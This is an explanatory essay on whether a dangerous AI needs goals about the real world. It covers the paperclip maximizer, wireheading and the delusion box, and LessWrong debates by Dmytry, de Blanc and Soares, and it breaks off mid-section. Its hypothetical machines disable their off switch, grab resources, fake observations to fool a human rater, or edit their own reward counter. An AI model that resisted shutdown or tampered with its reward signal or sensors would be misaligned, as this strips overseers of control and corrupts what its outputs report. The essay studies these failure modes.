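# Must a Dangerous AI Have Goals About the Real World, or Are Goals Over Its Internal Model Enough?

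## What a machine's goal can be about

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003, according to *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), an article from the data and analytics trade publisher TDWI. The imagined system is very capable, and it turns raw materials into paperclips and resists attempts to switch it off, because it could then make no more. Eventually it also uses the atoms in human bodies, without malice. The example has become a standard illustration of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

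An AI system gets information about the world only through signals. It builds a picture of its surroundings from these signals and uses that picture to choose actions. The goal of the machine in the story might therefore concern paperclips, as the story assumes, or it might concern something inside the machine, such as the camera image or a number in memory. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much this difference matters, and a small machine with known parts makes the disagreement easier to follow.

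### One machine and three goals

Suppose the machine controls a wire bender in a workshop. A camera hangs over the output tray. Software counts the paperclips in each image and writes the total, called the stored count, into memory. The software also sends the machine a reward, a number that rises with every new paperclip in the image.

The machine also has a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict the results of its actions. In Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, such an agent builds its model from its experience of actions and observations, and the model covers both the agent and its environment. The model typically contains expectations such as that a dropped ball will bounce. The workshop machine's model would include the facts that wire in the feeder becomes paperclips, that the bender sometimes jams, and that the camera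 image depends on what is in front of the lens.

Prediction alone does not settle what to do. For that the machine needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the machine tries to make as high as possible in expectation. "In expectation" means that it multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

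Here a is an action, s ranges over the outcomes that might follow, P(s | a) is the probability the world model assigns to s if the machine does a, and U(s) is the utility of s. Suppose the bender makes 100 paperclips in a good hour but jams one hour in ten and makes none. If U is the number of new paperclips, an hour of bending has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

The formula doesn't specify what U measures. The tray is empty, and the machine could do one of three things in the next hour: run the bender, tape a photograph of 1,000 paperclips over the lens, or write the number 1,000,000 directly into the stored count. The world model predicts the following averages.

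| Action | Paperclips in the tray | Paperclips in the camera image | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the bender | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Edit the stored count | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A goal about the outside world is met or not depending on how things are outside the agent, in this case on how many paperclips exist. A machine with that goal runs the bender. A goal about inputs depends only on the observations or reward signals the agent receives. A machine with that goal uses the photograph, because its reward depends on the image. A goal about an internal record depends on a value stored inside the agent, so the machine's best action is to edit the count.

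None of these machines makes an error. All three can have the same world model, including the correct prediction that a photograph adds nothing to the tray. They differ only in which column U takes its number from.

Other people can also make the columns differ. If a visitor drops a cloth over the lens while the bender runs, paperclips keep piling up, but the image goes dark and the count stops rising. If a thief empties the tray and leaves a photograph of a full one in front of the camera, the image still shows a full tray, but the paperclips are gone. On an ordinary working day, though, the three numbers rise together, so someone watching the machine make paperclips cannot tell from its behaviour which of them it pursues.

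### Reward, and the wire in "wireheading"

That ambiguity matters most for systems that learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. In Byrnes's account, such an agent learns to predict its surroundings, its immediate reward and, through what is called the value function, the longer-term total reward it can expect from a situation.

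The designers of such a system usually care about something in the environment, and they use the reward to convey it. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article in an online encyclopedia with much material on alignment, gives an example in which the designers want the agent to put one apricot on a plate. A human observer presses a reward button when they see it there. This works unless the agent can get the reward without supplying the apricot. It could do that with an easily made fake that fools the observer, or by seizing the button, altering the link between the button and the signal it receives, or taking over the reward channel itself.

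Arbital also states the problem formally. Let E₁ to Eₙ be facts about the environment that the agent cannot observe directly, with E₁ equal to 1 when the apricot is on the plate, and let R be the reward. In the first phase of training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only the first few of these facts vary, and within that range R equals E₁. They then allow more actions, which let the agent change some of the remaining facts. Certain settings of those facts yield reward more easily than apricots do, while E₁ is 0. Arbital predicts that an agent trained by current methods would earn R with apricots at first and switch to the easier route later. The article presents this set-up as a proposal that has not been tested. The reasoning behind the prediction does not depend on a test, however, because the goals "make E₁ equal 1" and "make R equal 1" lead to the same behaviour throughout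 the first phase, so the training signal cannot favour one over the other.

An obvious fix is to train the agent not to tamper with its reward. In a signed remark in the same article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that this would give the agent a goal about apricots. He imagines a stranger who starts interfering with the button. An agent whose goal is about the apricot itself, as the hidden cause of what it observes, should keep producing apricots. He is less hopeful about an agent that has only learned not to tamper in one particular way itself.

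The general name for this shortcut is wireheading, which means raising a measured value by changing the sensor, reward signal or record instead of the thing being measured. Taping the photograph over the lens and editing the stored count are both examples. The term comes from a wire placed in a rat's brain.

James Olds found the effect while watching a rat in an open test area, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). A hand-held button sent a quarter-second of alternating current through an electrode in the rat's brain. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. It then received further shocks only in that place. The laboratory next used a chamber where the animal could press a lever itself. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported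 that rats pressed the lever continually when the only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area of the brain. The two researchers inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself because the rate of reinforcement was comparable to that produced by natural rewards, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains. Olds reported in a later article, from 1956, that some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to the caption to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

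The parallel with the paperclip machine is close. Food and water normally activate an animal's reward system, but the lever activated it without either. The usual counterpart for artificial agents is the delusion box, a device in the environment that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced it in a formal paper in 2011. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard considers the analogy with the rat precise when an artificial agent learns from reward, because both the rat and the agent raise their reward through their own actions. An agent without a reward signal has nothing that corresponds exactly to the rat's wire, but Hibbard regards the delusion box as a natural extension of the idea to such agents.

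The rat had to receive the current before it sought more, but a machine with a good world model could predict the effect of the photograph without ever touching the lens. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence about what the machine will do once it has the opportunity.

*Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate has taken place, argues that a pure reward-seeker would tamper with its own inputs. Its utility function depends only on those inputs, so given the chance, it would replace them with whatever inputs indicate maximum reward, regardless of the effect on anything else. This conclusion holds for an agent whose utility is defined as its reward, but a system trained with reward may or may not be such an agent.

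### How an ordinary goal becomes dangerous

The danger in Bostrom's story comes from how the machine pursues a harmless goal. An instrumental goal is something, such as resources or staying switched on, that an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* lists several that would follow from a goal of making paperclips: matter and energy, efficient technology, and the science needed to develop it. The machine would also keep its utility function, because it would make fewer paperclips if it came to value something else.

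The workshop machine shows how this follows from the arithmetic. At 90 expected paperclips an hour, another year of continuous running is worth about 790,000 paperclips. If the operator switches the machine off tonight, that figure falls to nearly zero. U has no term for the operator's wishes. If the machine can disable the switch, and trying to do so would not lose more production than it saves, disabling the switch scores higher than leaving it alone. By the same calculation, acquiring more wire, benders and electricity raises the score, whoever owns them now.

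A modest target offers only limited protection. Suppose utility U is 1 if at least 1,000 paperclips exist at midnight and 0 otherwise, so that expected utility is the probability of success. With 1,000 paperclips in the tray, the machine might put that probability at 99.9 per cent, because the camera could have miscounted or someone could take one. A few hundred spares, a second camera or a lock on the workshop door would each raise the probability slightly. None of these carries any penalty, so a machine that maximizes expected utility has no point at which it stops.

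All of this reasoning assumes that the machine is capable enough to find and carry out such plans, and that U measures the number of paperclips in existence.

### Two meanings of "over the model"

People who discuss these questions often speak of an AI with values "over its internal model", a phrase that can describe two different kinds of machine.

It can mean that the machine computes its utility from the model. To assess an action, the machine predicts the state of the workshop that would follow, counts the paperclips in that predicted workshop, and uses the count as the utility. This is called a model-based utility function because it is computed from states of the world model, not directly from observations or reward. The calculation takes place inside the machine, but it estimates the number of paperclips in the tray.

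It can also mean that the utility is about the model, so the machine judges an action by what its own model or memory would contain afterwards. The goal is fulfilled once the memory holds the right content, regardless of what is in the tray. The machine that edits its stored count has this kind of goal.

The contrast is like that between a shopkeeper who wants to earn a profit and one who wants the ledger to show a profit. Both rely on the ledger for every decision, but only the second has a goal about the ledger and can achieve it by writing in a false figure.

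### The dilemma

A pseudonymous LessWrong user asked, "Does AI care about reality or just its own perception?", and argued that either answer creates problems for the usual case for AI risk.

If an AI cares only about its perception of paperclips, some catastrophe stories seem to fail. Such a system should not much mind a shutdown, since once it is off there is no perception left to optimize. Nor should it care what later AI systems do, which removes one supposed motive for feigning good behaviour in training, namely to help a more powerful successor with the same aims. (Some reply that a system seeking only its own reward would still have cause to take control.)

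If an AI can instead care about the paperclips themselves, then some training method has succeeded in attaching its goal to the world, and a safe goal seems easier to give it. The questioner, RedFishBlueFish, gave an example in *All of RedFishBlueFish's Comments + Replies*. A system rewarded whenever it sees a paperclip is hard to penalize for killing people, because a human death is difficult to recognize from sensory input alone. If designers can score training runs by the number of paperclips actually created, they could also subtract points for the number of people who die. RedFishBlueFish admitted to knowing little about such training methods, and critics answer that a goal about the world can still be the wrong goal.

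## The case that danger requires goals about the outside world

In 2012, a LessWrong commenter who posted as Dmytry and later, it seems, as private_messaging gave a fuller version of the first half of that dilemma. He accepted that a machine with a goal about real paperclips could be very harmful, but objected that nobody knew how to build one. He argued that the software people did know how to build, if it ever became capable enough, would meet its goal by altering itself or its inputs and would not need to turn the world into paperclips.

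In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarized the reasoning under attack in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute worked on the dangers of advanced AI. As Karnofsky summarized its case, someone may build an AI vastly more intelligent than humans within the next 20 to 100 years. The AI will probably have a utility function and enough power to reshape the world to maximize it, so everything depends on whether the function fits what humans want. Karnofsky complained that the Institute seemed simply to assume the AI would have a central utility function, while Dmytry asked what such a function could refer to.

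LessWrong defines the utility of the paperclip maximizer, the standard example, as linear in the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. No camera can measure that total, since most of it lies in the future and much of it is out of view, so a programmer has to give the machine something it can compute.

### The argument in five premises

Dmytry's comments ran across several threads, but the argument in them has a clear order:

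1. The software that engineers know how to build maximizes, if it maximizes anything, the output of a function computed from internal representations.
2. Any action that raises that output is a valid solution. This includes changing the representations, the inputs behind them, or the function itself.
3. A general system that can improve itself would find such solutions.
4. Catastrophe scenarios assume a goal that rules these solutions out, so that only real paperclips count.
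5. Nobody knows how to define a goal of that kind for a machine.

He concluded that the scenarios describe a tiny and so far purely theoretical class of AI, and that people mistake it for AI in general.

Dmytry supported premise 1 by describing how engineers turn an intention into a program. Suppose someone wants a car to drive itself comfortably from one place to another. One part of the software sets up a mathematical problem, such as finding the smoothest path across a map, and another part solves it. The software then displays the solution or sends it to the motors. The solver can use the whole map at once, described in terms of features such as roads and bends, while the car has only its sensors. Engineers could not replace the map with a detailed physics simulation, because the car would then be a collection of atoms too, and it is too hard to say which movements of atoms amount to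 a comfortable ride. In Dmytry's view, only the engineer wants the car to arrive, and nobody knows how to break an intention down into parts that are not themselves intentions.

He made the same point with an aircraft wing. A program can search for a good wing by running a fluid simulator a vast number of times and keeping the shapes that perform best. The program maximizes a number that the simulator returns, but people describe it as optimizing wings, which makes it easy to imagine a machine that wants good wings to exist. If a bug in the simulator credits a crinkled edge with impossible lift, the program will select the crinkled edge and will have done well by its own measure. To optimize a wing in the real world, a system would have to model its surroundings, optimize inside that model and then construct the result. It would also have to solve what philosophers call the symbol grounding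 problem, which is how a symbol inside a system comes to stand for a thing outside it.

Dmytry thought the vocabulary of the debate hid this gap. Some forum users preferred the word "optimizer" to "intelligence", and one defined it as a process that modifies its environment to reach a predetermined result. Dmytry replied that this describes the AI in the frightening scenarios and almost nothing else, since programs that design circuits or wings do not act on their environment at all.

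### Why altering the record counts as success

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose a programmer has the workshop machine look for actions that make a test for 1,000 paperclips return "true". Besides making paperclips, it can rewrite the test or attach a wire to the memory chip that holds the count. Dmytry insisted that pleasure has nothing to do with this. The machine would tamper with the test because tampering is the best solution to the problem it was given, and it remains a solution even if the programmer dislikes it.

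He offered an explanation for why ordinary programs don't behave this way. The wing program cannot tamper with its simulator because nothing in its search space refers to the simulator. Engineers use constraints to keep other systems from tampering. Neither protection is secure in a system general enough to redesign its own parts, because such a system can also change the test and the constraints.

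One practical answer is to keep the system narrow, so that tampering never comes up as an option. But a narrow system is unlikely to improve itself without limit, as the catastrophe scenarios require. Dmytry accused his opponents of overlooking this conflict when they imagined a tool too limited to rewrite its own goal, yet feared it was general enough to design a better version of itself.

He also found the usual story of a misunderstood command oddly specific, because only a very narrow range of misunderstandings would produce the catastrophe. An AI asked to make paperclips could put one in a box of mirrors and report infinitely many. To turn the universe into paperclips instead, it must understand the request well enough to reject the mirrors, yet not understand that the speaker wants only as many paperclips as are useful, and doesn't want them the size of a quark. This argument is weaker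 than the one about altering the record, because it applies only to an AI that takes its goal from a spoken request. Another AI could know exactly what the speaker meant and still not have the goal of complying.

### The counter and the paperclips

In his comments, Dmytry partly accepts and partly replaces Karnofsky's earlier distinction between tools and agents. In Karnofsky's version, both kinds of software first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the available data. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries it out. A programmer can usually choose between the two because the calculation and the execution are separate steps.

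Dmytry decides whether an AI is a tool by looking at what it calculates. His tool for making paperclips has a world model with a paperclip counter defined inside it, and a problem-solving component searches for whatever maximizes the counter's output. Even if someone connects it to sensors and motors and lets it run without human approval, it is still a tool in his sense, although Karnofsky would call it an agent. It lacks what Dmytry calls "real world intentionality", which amounts to having a goal about the outside world.

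His agent has that property. It wants paperclips to exist, and it tries to understand the world better so that it knows whether its efforts are working. If someone proposed adjusting the software that interprets a system's camera to report more paperclips, the tool would count the change as progress, but the agent would refuse because it would reason that a corrupted count leads to worse decisions and so to fewer actual paperclips.

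Parents show the same attitude when they want their children to be safe and would not settle for a false belief that they are. Dmytry used this example himself, but pointed out that a parent's ideas of "my children" and "safe" are also representations in a mind, which the parent can revise. He doubted that humans fully have goals about the world. He suggested that people seem to work with a list of solutions they regard as wrong, and that they happily manipulate their own inputs with fiction, art and pornography. Nobody has a certain example of a being with full power to modify itself that kept a goal about the world, but nobody has watched such a being abandon its goals either, so the lack of evidence favors neither side.

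In another comment he restated the contrast as a confusion between two uses of the word "utility":

| | What it is | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "UtilityA" | The economist's concept, used to predict what people will choose | Things people care about, such as a house or a safe child |
| "UtilityB" | A mathematical function inside a model-based agent, which takes a description of the world as its input | Real objects only if a human reader supplies the connection |

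A sufficiently capable machine that ruthlessly maximized utilityB would alter the function's inputs. He thought the catastrophe scenarios combine the mathematics of utilityB with the meaning of utilityA. He also thought that truly maximizing utilityA is probably logically impossible for any agent that is part of the world it acts on, or at least would need major advances in formal philosophy. His comment doesn't prove the impossibility, but his argument requires only that nobody knows how to build such a maximizer.

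Other users disputed the step from "computed inside the machine" to "satisfied inside the machine", most directly in an exchange about a paperclip-maker in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid. Dmytry replied in part that many different states of the world can look identical in a machine's model. Users agreed more about premise 5. One wrote that a paperclip maximizer is safe from wireheading because it would recognize that a distorted sensor departs from the true state of the world, and the obvious reply was to ask how the machine defines the true state. Another, who thought goals defined over a world model were a promising line of research, believed that nobody could yet make an AI reliably maximize real paperclips, even with infinite computing power.

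### What Dmytry conceded

Dmytry conceded that an AI might be extremely harmful if someone managed to give it a goal defined in the territory rather than the map (the forum's common terms for the thing represented and its representation), in a form it could not satisfy by wireheading. He disagreed with the risk writers about whether such a machine is likely to exist. He did not claim that intelligence would make a machine benign, or that a real paperclip maximizer would come to see its goal as foolish.

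His other concession is that a system with no such goal could still be dangerous. His example was a narrow AI that designs a virus by simulation, using models of the human immune system and of how people and health authorities would respond. If someone connected it to an automated laboratory that released what it designed, it could kill everyone. The program would not tamper with its own goal, because its simulated world need not include the program itself. In his view, it would also have no goals about anything outside the simulation. He compared the case to people using a protein-folding program to make a plague, and the program to a glorified thermostat.

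That example shows that a system without a goal about the outside world can still cause a catastrophe if humans connect its answers to the world. Dmytry did not see this as damaging to his argument, because he thought the people who worried about artificial general intelligence had a different danger in mind, a machine that adopts its own plans and resists interference. He may be right about what they meant, but anyone who wants to know whether advanced software could kill people has less reason to care how the deaths would come about.

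Other commenters made the same point with simpler machines. One said the Roomba, a cleaning robot, has no internal estimate of how clean the room is, so it can't falsely believe it has finished, yet an hour later the floor is cleaner. (Others noted that the robot does roughly estimate the room's size and uses that to decide when to stop.) The commenter concluded that whether a machine models the world is partly an implementation detail, and a separate question from whether people want to live with the consequences of its actions.

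### Can anyone write the goal down?

The most careful treatment of premise 5 is in a later question on the forum, *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* It starts from a familiar example in which someone builds a superintelligent AI and gives it a utility function that equals 1 if the person has coffee and 0 otherwise. The post considers five ways someone might install even such a foolish function, a step that discussions usually skip to focus on how badly things would go.

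One could define "having coffee" in terms of physics, as a property of an arrangement of atoms. A crude definition is easy to write, such as one that requires atoms with the composition of coffee to be close to the atoms of the person's body. But the usual worry about AI concerns a definition that looks sensible to clever people and contains a loophole they missed, and nobody knows how to begin writing a definition even that good. The writer compares the task to recognizing cats in photographs by formally defining "cat" in terms of pixels. No researcher would attempt this, and anyone who could do it would not need the AI.

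The AI could also be trained by trial and error, with a person telling it after each attempt whether they now have coffee. The writer sets this route aside because nobody specified the resulting utility function in advance, though the usual concerns about how such training can go wrong still apply.

Asking an AI that understands English for coffee assumes that it can turn the request into a formal utility function and is motivated to do so. The designer must therefore first give it the goal of converting human requests into utility functions and maximizing them, which looks far harder to formalize than the goal of getting coffee. Present-day language models make it much easier to assume that an AI could understand the request, but its motivation to carry it out is still an assumption.

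An AI that manipulates formal systems could instead receive the instruction in a formal language. This approach has the same flaw, and it also assumes that someone has already formalized "I have coffee", which was the original problem.

Finally, one might object that a person could surely decide to pursue coffee and nothing else, which would show that such an agent is possible. The writer replies that if this person tried to formalize the goal, they would meet all the earlier difficulties. If they instead relied on an ordinary human sense of having coffee, they would not be maximizing a formal function specified beforehand.

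The question includes one exception. Designers can easily write a formal goal about a purely formal subject, such as playing chess well or proving Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. A superintelligence with such a goal might conceivably turn all available matter into computers. Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter similarly suggested that "find a proof of theorem X, possibly using resources from the external world" might be easier to formalize than most goals that involve the outside world. The reply was that a designer cannot describe the desired state of the world in advance, because nobody has the proof yet. It would be easier to specify that a proof-checking device should report "valid", but then the obvious way to achieve the goal is to tamper with the device. So even a mathematical goal may turn into a goal about a device's reading once the machine has to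 act on physical objects to reach it.

Much of the theoretical work on AI safety proves results about utility functions, such as that naive attempts to give an AI an off switch fail because the AI disables it. The writer argues that if nobody can install a chosen utility function about the real world, those proofs don't carry over to the real world, and safety depends on how people train AI systems and what values the training embeds. The writer acknowledges that a sufficiently coherent agent always has some utility function that describes its preferences, but that doesn't help a designer who wants to choose it in advance.

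One respondent largely agreed, and thought that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in making it possible for an AI to have formally specified preferences about the world at all. The respondent pointed to ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of a learned world model correspond to the things a goal is meant to be about. Another respondent argued that designers already specify goals in a weaker sense. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, finds winning moves without any idea of what Go or winning is. This respondent suggested that a real paperclip maximizer might similarly just do things that people interpret as maximizing paperclips.

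Training is the only one of the five routes that the coffee question does not show to be blocked, and it matters most for the larger argument. A trained system can acquire a goal that nobody wrote down. Parents care about their children even though evolution never specified a formal concept of a child's safety, though Dmytry would qualify this example. The coffee question therefore strongly supports the claim that nobody can specify a goal about the outside world by hand, but it gives little support to the claim that no AI will ever have one.

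### What writers on risk had assumed

Premise 4 describes other people's arguments, and at least one paper from the same year fits it well. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), both at the Singularity Institute, argued that a machine far better than humans at achieving its goals would be disastrous if those goals were wrong, and that human values are too complex to specify easily. The advanced AI they have in mind is a future design with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs". In a footnote, they exclude the reinforcement learning agents of the day, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward. Such an agent may wirehead, and it may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

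A second footnote defines the power of such a machine as its expected performance across a broad class of goals, including goals about states of affairs in the world. It also notes that other researchers had argued that reinforcement learners cannot have such goals. The paper openly limits its case to the class of AI that Dmytry considered theoretical, and it doesn't explain how to build such an AI. Its argument about human values doesn't need that explanation, because it concerns what would happen if someone gave such a machine one moral theory or another. But readers would need the explanation to judge how likely the disaster is.

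Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a case that is easy to confuse with wireheading. If a designer defined pleasure as anything that works as a reward signal, a machine that maximized such signals might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each maximizing its own signal. This goal is about the outside world, even though it involves reward, because it depends on how many such minds exist.

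Dmytry also made the broader accusation that people on the forum simply took goals about the world for granted. One user corrected him, saying that the paperclip maximizer was mainly meant to illustrate instrumental goals, and that risk writers had also long worked with AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its past observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Its utility depends on what it receives, which the user noted was why people on the forum described it as a wireheader. He compared it to humans who choose pornography and birth control over sex and offspring. He added that several well-known writers on AI risk thought building a paperclip maximizer would be much of the way to building a safe AI,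 because its builders would already have solved the problem of connecting a goal to a world model.

The reply is right about the history. Risk writers knew the difference between a goal about inputs and a goal about the world, and some of them considered goals about the world an unsolved problem. But that agreement supports premise 5, and the reply does not establish whether an agent like AIXI would be safe.

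### Necessary for danger, or just unlikely?

The argument as a whole contains two claims that people tend to accept or reject together. One is that a goal about the outside world is necessary for an AI to be dangerous. The other is that people are unlikely to build an AI with such a goal. Let G stand for the event that a highly capable AI has a goal about the outside world, and C for a catastrophe caused by a highly capable AI. Then, assuming that someone builds such an AI:

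P(C) = P(G) × P(C | G) + P(not G) × P(C | not G)

The necessity claim is that P(C | not G) is close to zero, and the likelihood claim is that P(G) is small. Dmytry's reassuring conclusion needs both. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable AI in twenty has a goal about the world, and that half of those lead to catastrophe. If the rest are harmless, the total risk is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. If one in ten of the rest also leads to catastrophe, they add 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5 per cent, and most of the risk comes from AIs without such a goal.

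Nobody can write down a formal definition of coffee, but this is evidence only about P(G), and only to the extent that designers write goals by hand instead of training them in. Dmytry's own example of the automated virus laboratory is evidence about P(C | not G), and it counts against the broad claim that danger requires goals about the world. He can still defend the narrower claim that a general AI acting on its own initiative, with no goal about the world, would tamper with its own record and leave people alone. That claim depends on premise 2 and on the assumption that a machine that has secured a perfect record has no further use for the world.

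## The case that values computed from an internal model are enough

Dmytry argues that because a machine calculates its utility internally, an internal change would satisfy it. People often reason the same way about human selfishness. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), Peter de Blanc, a LessWrong contributor, tried to show where this reasoning fails. A function's domain is the set of inputs it takes.

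De Blanc calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world. His example is pleasure minus pain. A function that counts living humans is not perception-determined. The outside world affects a person's decisions only through the state of that person's mind, so a person would make the same choice in two different worlds that produced exactly the same mind. Some people conclude that the utility function must take a state of mind as its input, so that a person can only choose between experiences they expect to have. De Blanc argues against this view, which implies that someone who would die to save others must expect a few moments of satisfaction great enough to outweigh the rest of their life.

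De Blanc found this psychologically unrealistic. He suspected, without a reference, that the brain registers joy and pain one unit at a time, like tally marks, and so cannot fit a lifetime's worth into a few seconds. But his main objection was to the logic. In an expected-utility calculation, an agent assigns a number to each future that might follow from a plan. If its utility is pleasure minus pain, each number comes from the part of the predicted future that describes the agent's own later mind. The agent could also use the rest of the predicted future, for example by counting how many people there are or how many of them have ice cream cones. Its preferences would still satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty.

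De Blanc concludes that the argument confuses the mind doing the calculation with the future minds it predicts. Write s for a predicted future and m(s) for the agent's own mind in that future. A perception-determined function then has the form

U(s) = f(m(s))

The agent computes U from s, which is a description in its own world model, but this gives it no reason to ignore everything in s except m(s). Hibbard later formally defined agents that compute utility from the modelled world in this way.

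### Two pills and a bribe

A commenter on de Blanc's post offered a test case in which someone's best friend is deathly ill and the person must choose between two pills. Pill A cures the friend but convinces the chooser for life that the friend died, and the two never meet again. Pill B lets the friend die but convinces the chooser that the friend recovered and lives on another planet, and the chooser occasionally hallucinates pleasant conversations with the friend. A person with a perception-determined utility function should take pill B. The commenter presumed that people would choose pill A because they want their friend to be healthy, not just to believe that the friend is healthy.

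The case depends on the person knowing, when they choose, what each pill does. Both futures they predict include the friend's real condition and their own later belief about it. That later belief will be false whichever pill they take, but they choose using the beliefs they have now.

Someone objected that a hallucination the chooser could never distinguish from the friend might itself be a thinking person. Another example avoids this complication by asking whether someone would kill a stranger for $100 if drugs or hypnosis then permanently erased the memory. One commenter expected that many people he knew would agree for $100,000, but few would for $100. An agent that cared only about its own later experience should accept any sum that outweighs the unpleasantness of the act and the risk of punishment, so a much higher price suggests that people also care about the victim. As another commenter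 pointed out, it could also reflect distrust of the offer. These thought experiments are about what people say they would do, so they can't settle what motivates people in practice. For the argument about machines, it is enough that a preference for pill A is coherent.

In the most serious reply to de Blanc, a commenter argued that an agent has access only to its sense data, so it must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can use a utility function about the world. The commenter concluded that any such function an agent can calculate is one kind of perception-determined function.

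This is correct about the calculation, but it conflates two sets of perceptions. The agent calculates from perceptions it already has, which serve as evidence about what each action would do. De Blanc's perception-determined function scores the perceptions the agent will have later. In the pill case, the evidence is what the person has learned about the two pills. It is the same whichever pill they choose, and from it they can predict that their friend will be alive if they choose pill A and dead if they choose pill B. An agent can therefore calculate everything from its perceptions and still reject a plan that would give it pleasant but false ones.

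De Blanc's argument shows only that a goal about the world is possible. Another commenter noted that a utility function could count the paperclips in an agent's field of vision and still be coherent. One commenter expected the first reasonably intelligent machines to have goals determined by perception, because engineers would find them much easier to build.

### The stamp collector

Nate Soares, a writer on AI safety, applied similar reasoning to a machine in *The Stamp Collector* (2015), an allegory for people who believe they can only care about their own feelings. In the story, some philosophers find a robot that always picks whichever option leads to the most stamps in its inventory, so they call it a stamp collector. Then they discover that it is a computer program with a few sensors that works from a model of the world. One of them decides that it can't be collecting stamps, since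 the stamps are outside its head. They agree that it must be maximizing a stamp counter in its memory.

Soares calls this the homunculus error, after the imaginary little person inside the head who does the seeing and choosing. The philosophers picture such a person with direct control over the robot's memory and only indirect contact with its inventory, but the program has no special access to either. Its outputs have to cause a physical change in the world whether it is putting a higher number in a memory chip or adding a stamp to the inventory. Changing the chip may be much easier, but that only matters if the program gives a higher score to outcomes with a higher number in the chip.

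Soares also accuses the philosophers of explaining choice by more choice, like explaining a red wall by saying it is made of tiny red atoms. They say that the robot picks stamps because it picks a high counter value, which leaves the picking unexplained. His own explanation avoids this gap because it describes how the robot chooses. The program predicts how many stamps each action would leave in the inventory and outputs the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to giving the robot a model-based utility function.

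Someone could also build a robot that maximizes its counter. It would predict how each action changes the world and how that change affects one location in its memory, then choose the action that raises the value there the most. Soares considers this explanation of a robot's behavior more complicated and therefore less likely before any test, but it can be tested. In the story, a character who has found a way to raise the counter offers the robot a choice between getting one stamp and getting no stamps but having ten added to its counter. If the inventory and the counter both start at zero, the robot's model predicts these outcomes:

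| Option | Stamps in the inventory | Number in the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Take one stamp | 1 | 1 |
| Accept the edit | 0 | 10 |

A utility function on the stamp variable scores taking the stamp 1 and accepting the edit 0, so a robot with it takes the stamp, as the robot in the story does. A utility function on the counter variable scores the same options 1 and 10, so a robot with it accepts the edit. Both robots compute these scores inside the same model, with the same predictions.

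The arithmetic shows that Dmytry's second premise, that any action which raises the function's output is a valid solution, is ambiguous. "Output" could mean the score the program calculates while it compares its options, or the number that will be in memory after it acts. The edit raises the number in memory to ten, but a robot whose utility function counts stamps gives the edit a score of zero. The robot would also give zero to a plan to rewrite the utility function so that it always returns a huge value, because it would judge the plan by its current function and the plan produces no stamps.

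Refusing larger offers puts a tighter limit on how much the robot could value its counter. Suppose its utility were stamps plus w times the counter. Taking the stamp would be worth 1 + w, and an edit of size N would be worth w × N, so the robot would refuse the edit only if w were less than 1/(N − 1). Refusing an edit of ten shows that w is below one ninth, and refusing an edit of about a million shows that it is below one in a million. In the story, the robot still takes the stamp when the second offer is a number far too large to write out, and again when the offer is to set the counter to its maximum.

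Each refusal should count heavily against the philosophers' theory, but they add an assumption to save it each time. After the first refusal, they say that refusing must itself have "stampyness", a hidden extra value h. In the table's terms, 1 + h must be greater than 10. When the offer grows, they decide that h grows with it. When the character offers the maximum, they propose another hidden counter, which registers a tiny reward at the instant of choosing, before anyone can interfere. If h can take whatever value the last result requires, the theory fits every choice the robot could make, so it can't predict what the robot will do.

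Soares sees the same habit in people who insist that humans only pursue pleasure. If someone gives money to charity, these people say that giving it must have brought the donor more pleasure than spending it would have. If a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, they look for a moment of pleasure in her decision. A commenter on de Blanc's post had offered a defence of this sort, suggesting that people who say they would die for others enjoy thinking of themselves that way at the moment they say it.

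But the robot is fictional, and it takes the stamp because Soares wrote the story that way. The offers would be a good test of a real system, though the story isn't evidence of how one would respond. Even if a real system refused the edit, the refusal would be hard to interpret without knowing what the system understood. A robot whose model contained nothing about its own counter would also take the stamp, because it would see nothing to gain from the edit. It might behave differently after learning what the counter does.

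### A paperclip maker in the Game of Life

Dmytry had his longest argument about these points in 2012, in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong thread that the mathematician Stuart Armstrong started. His main opponent, a user called cousin_it, relied on a design from his own earlier post, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*.

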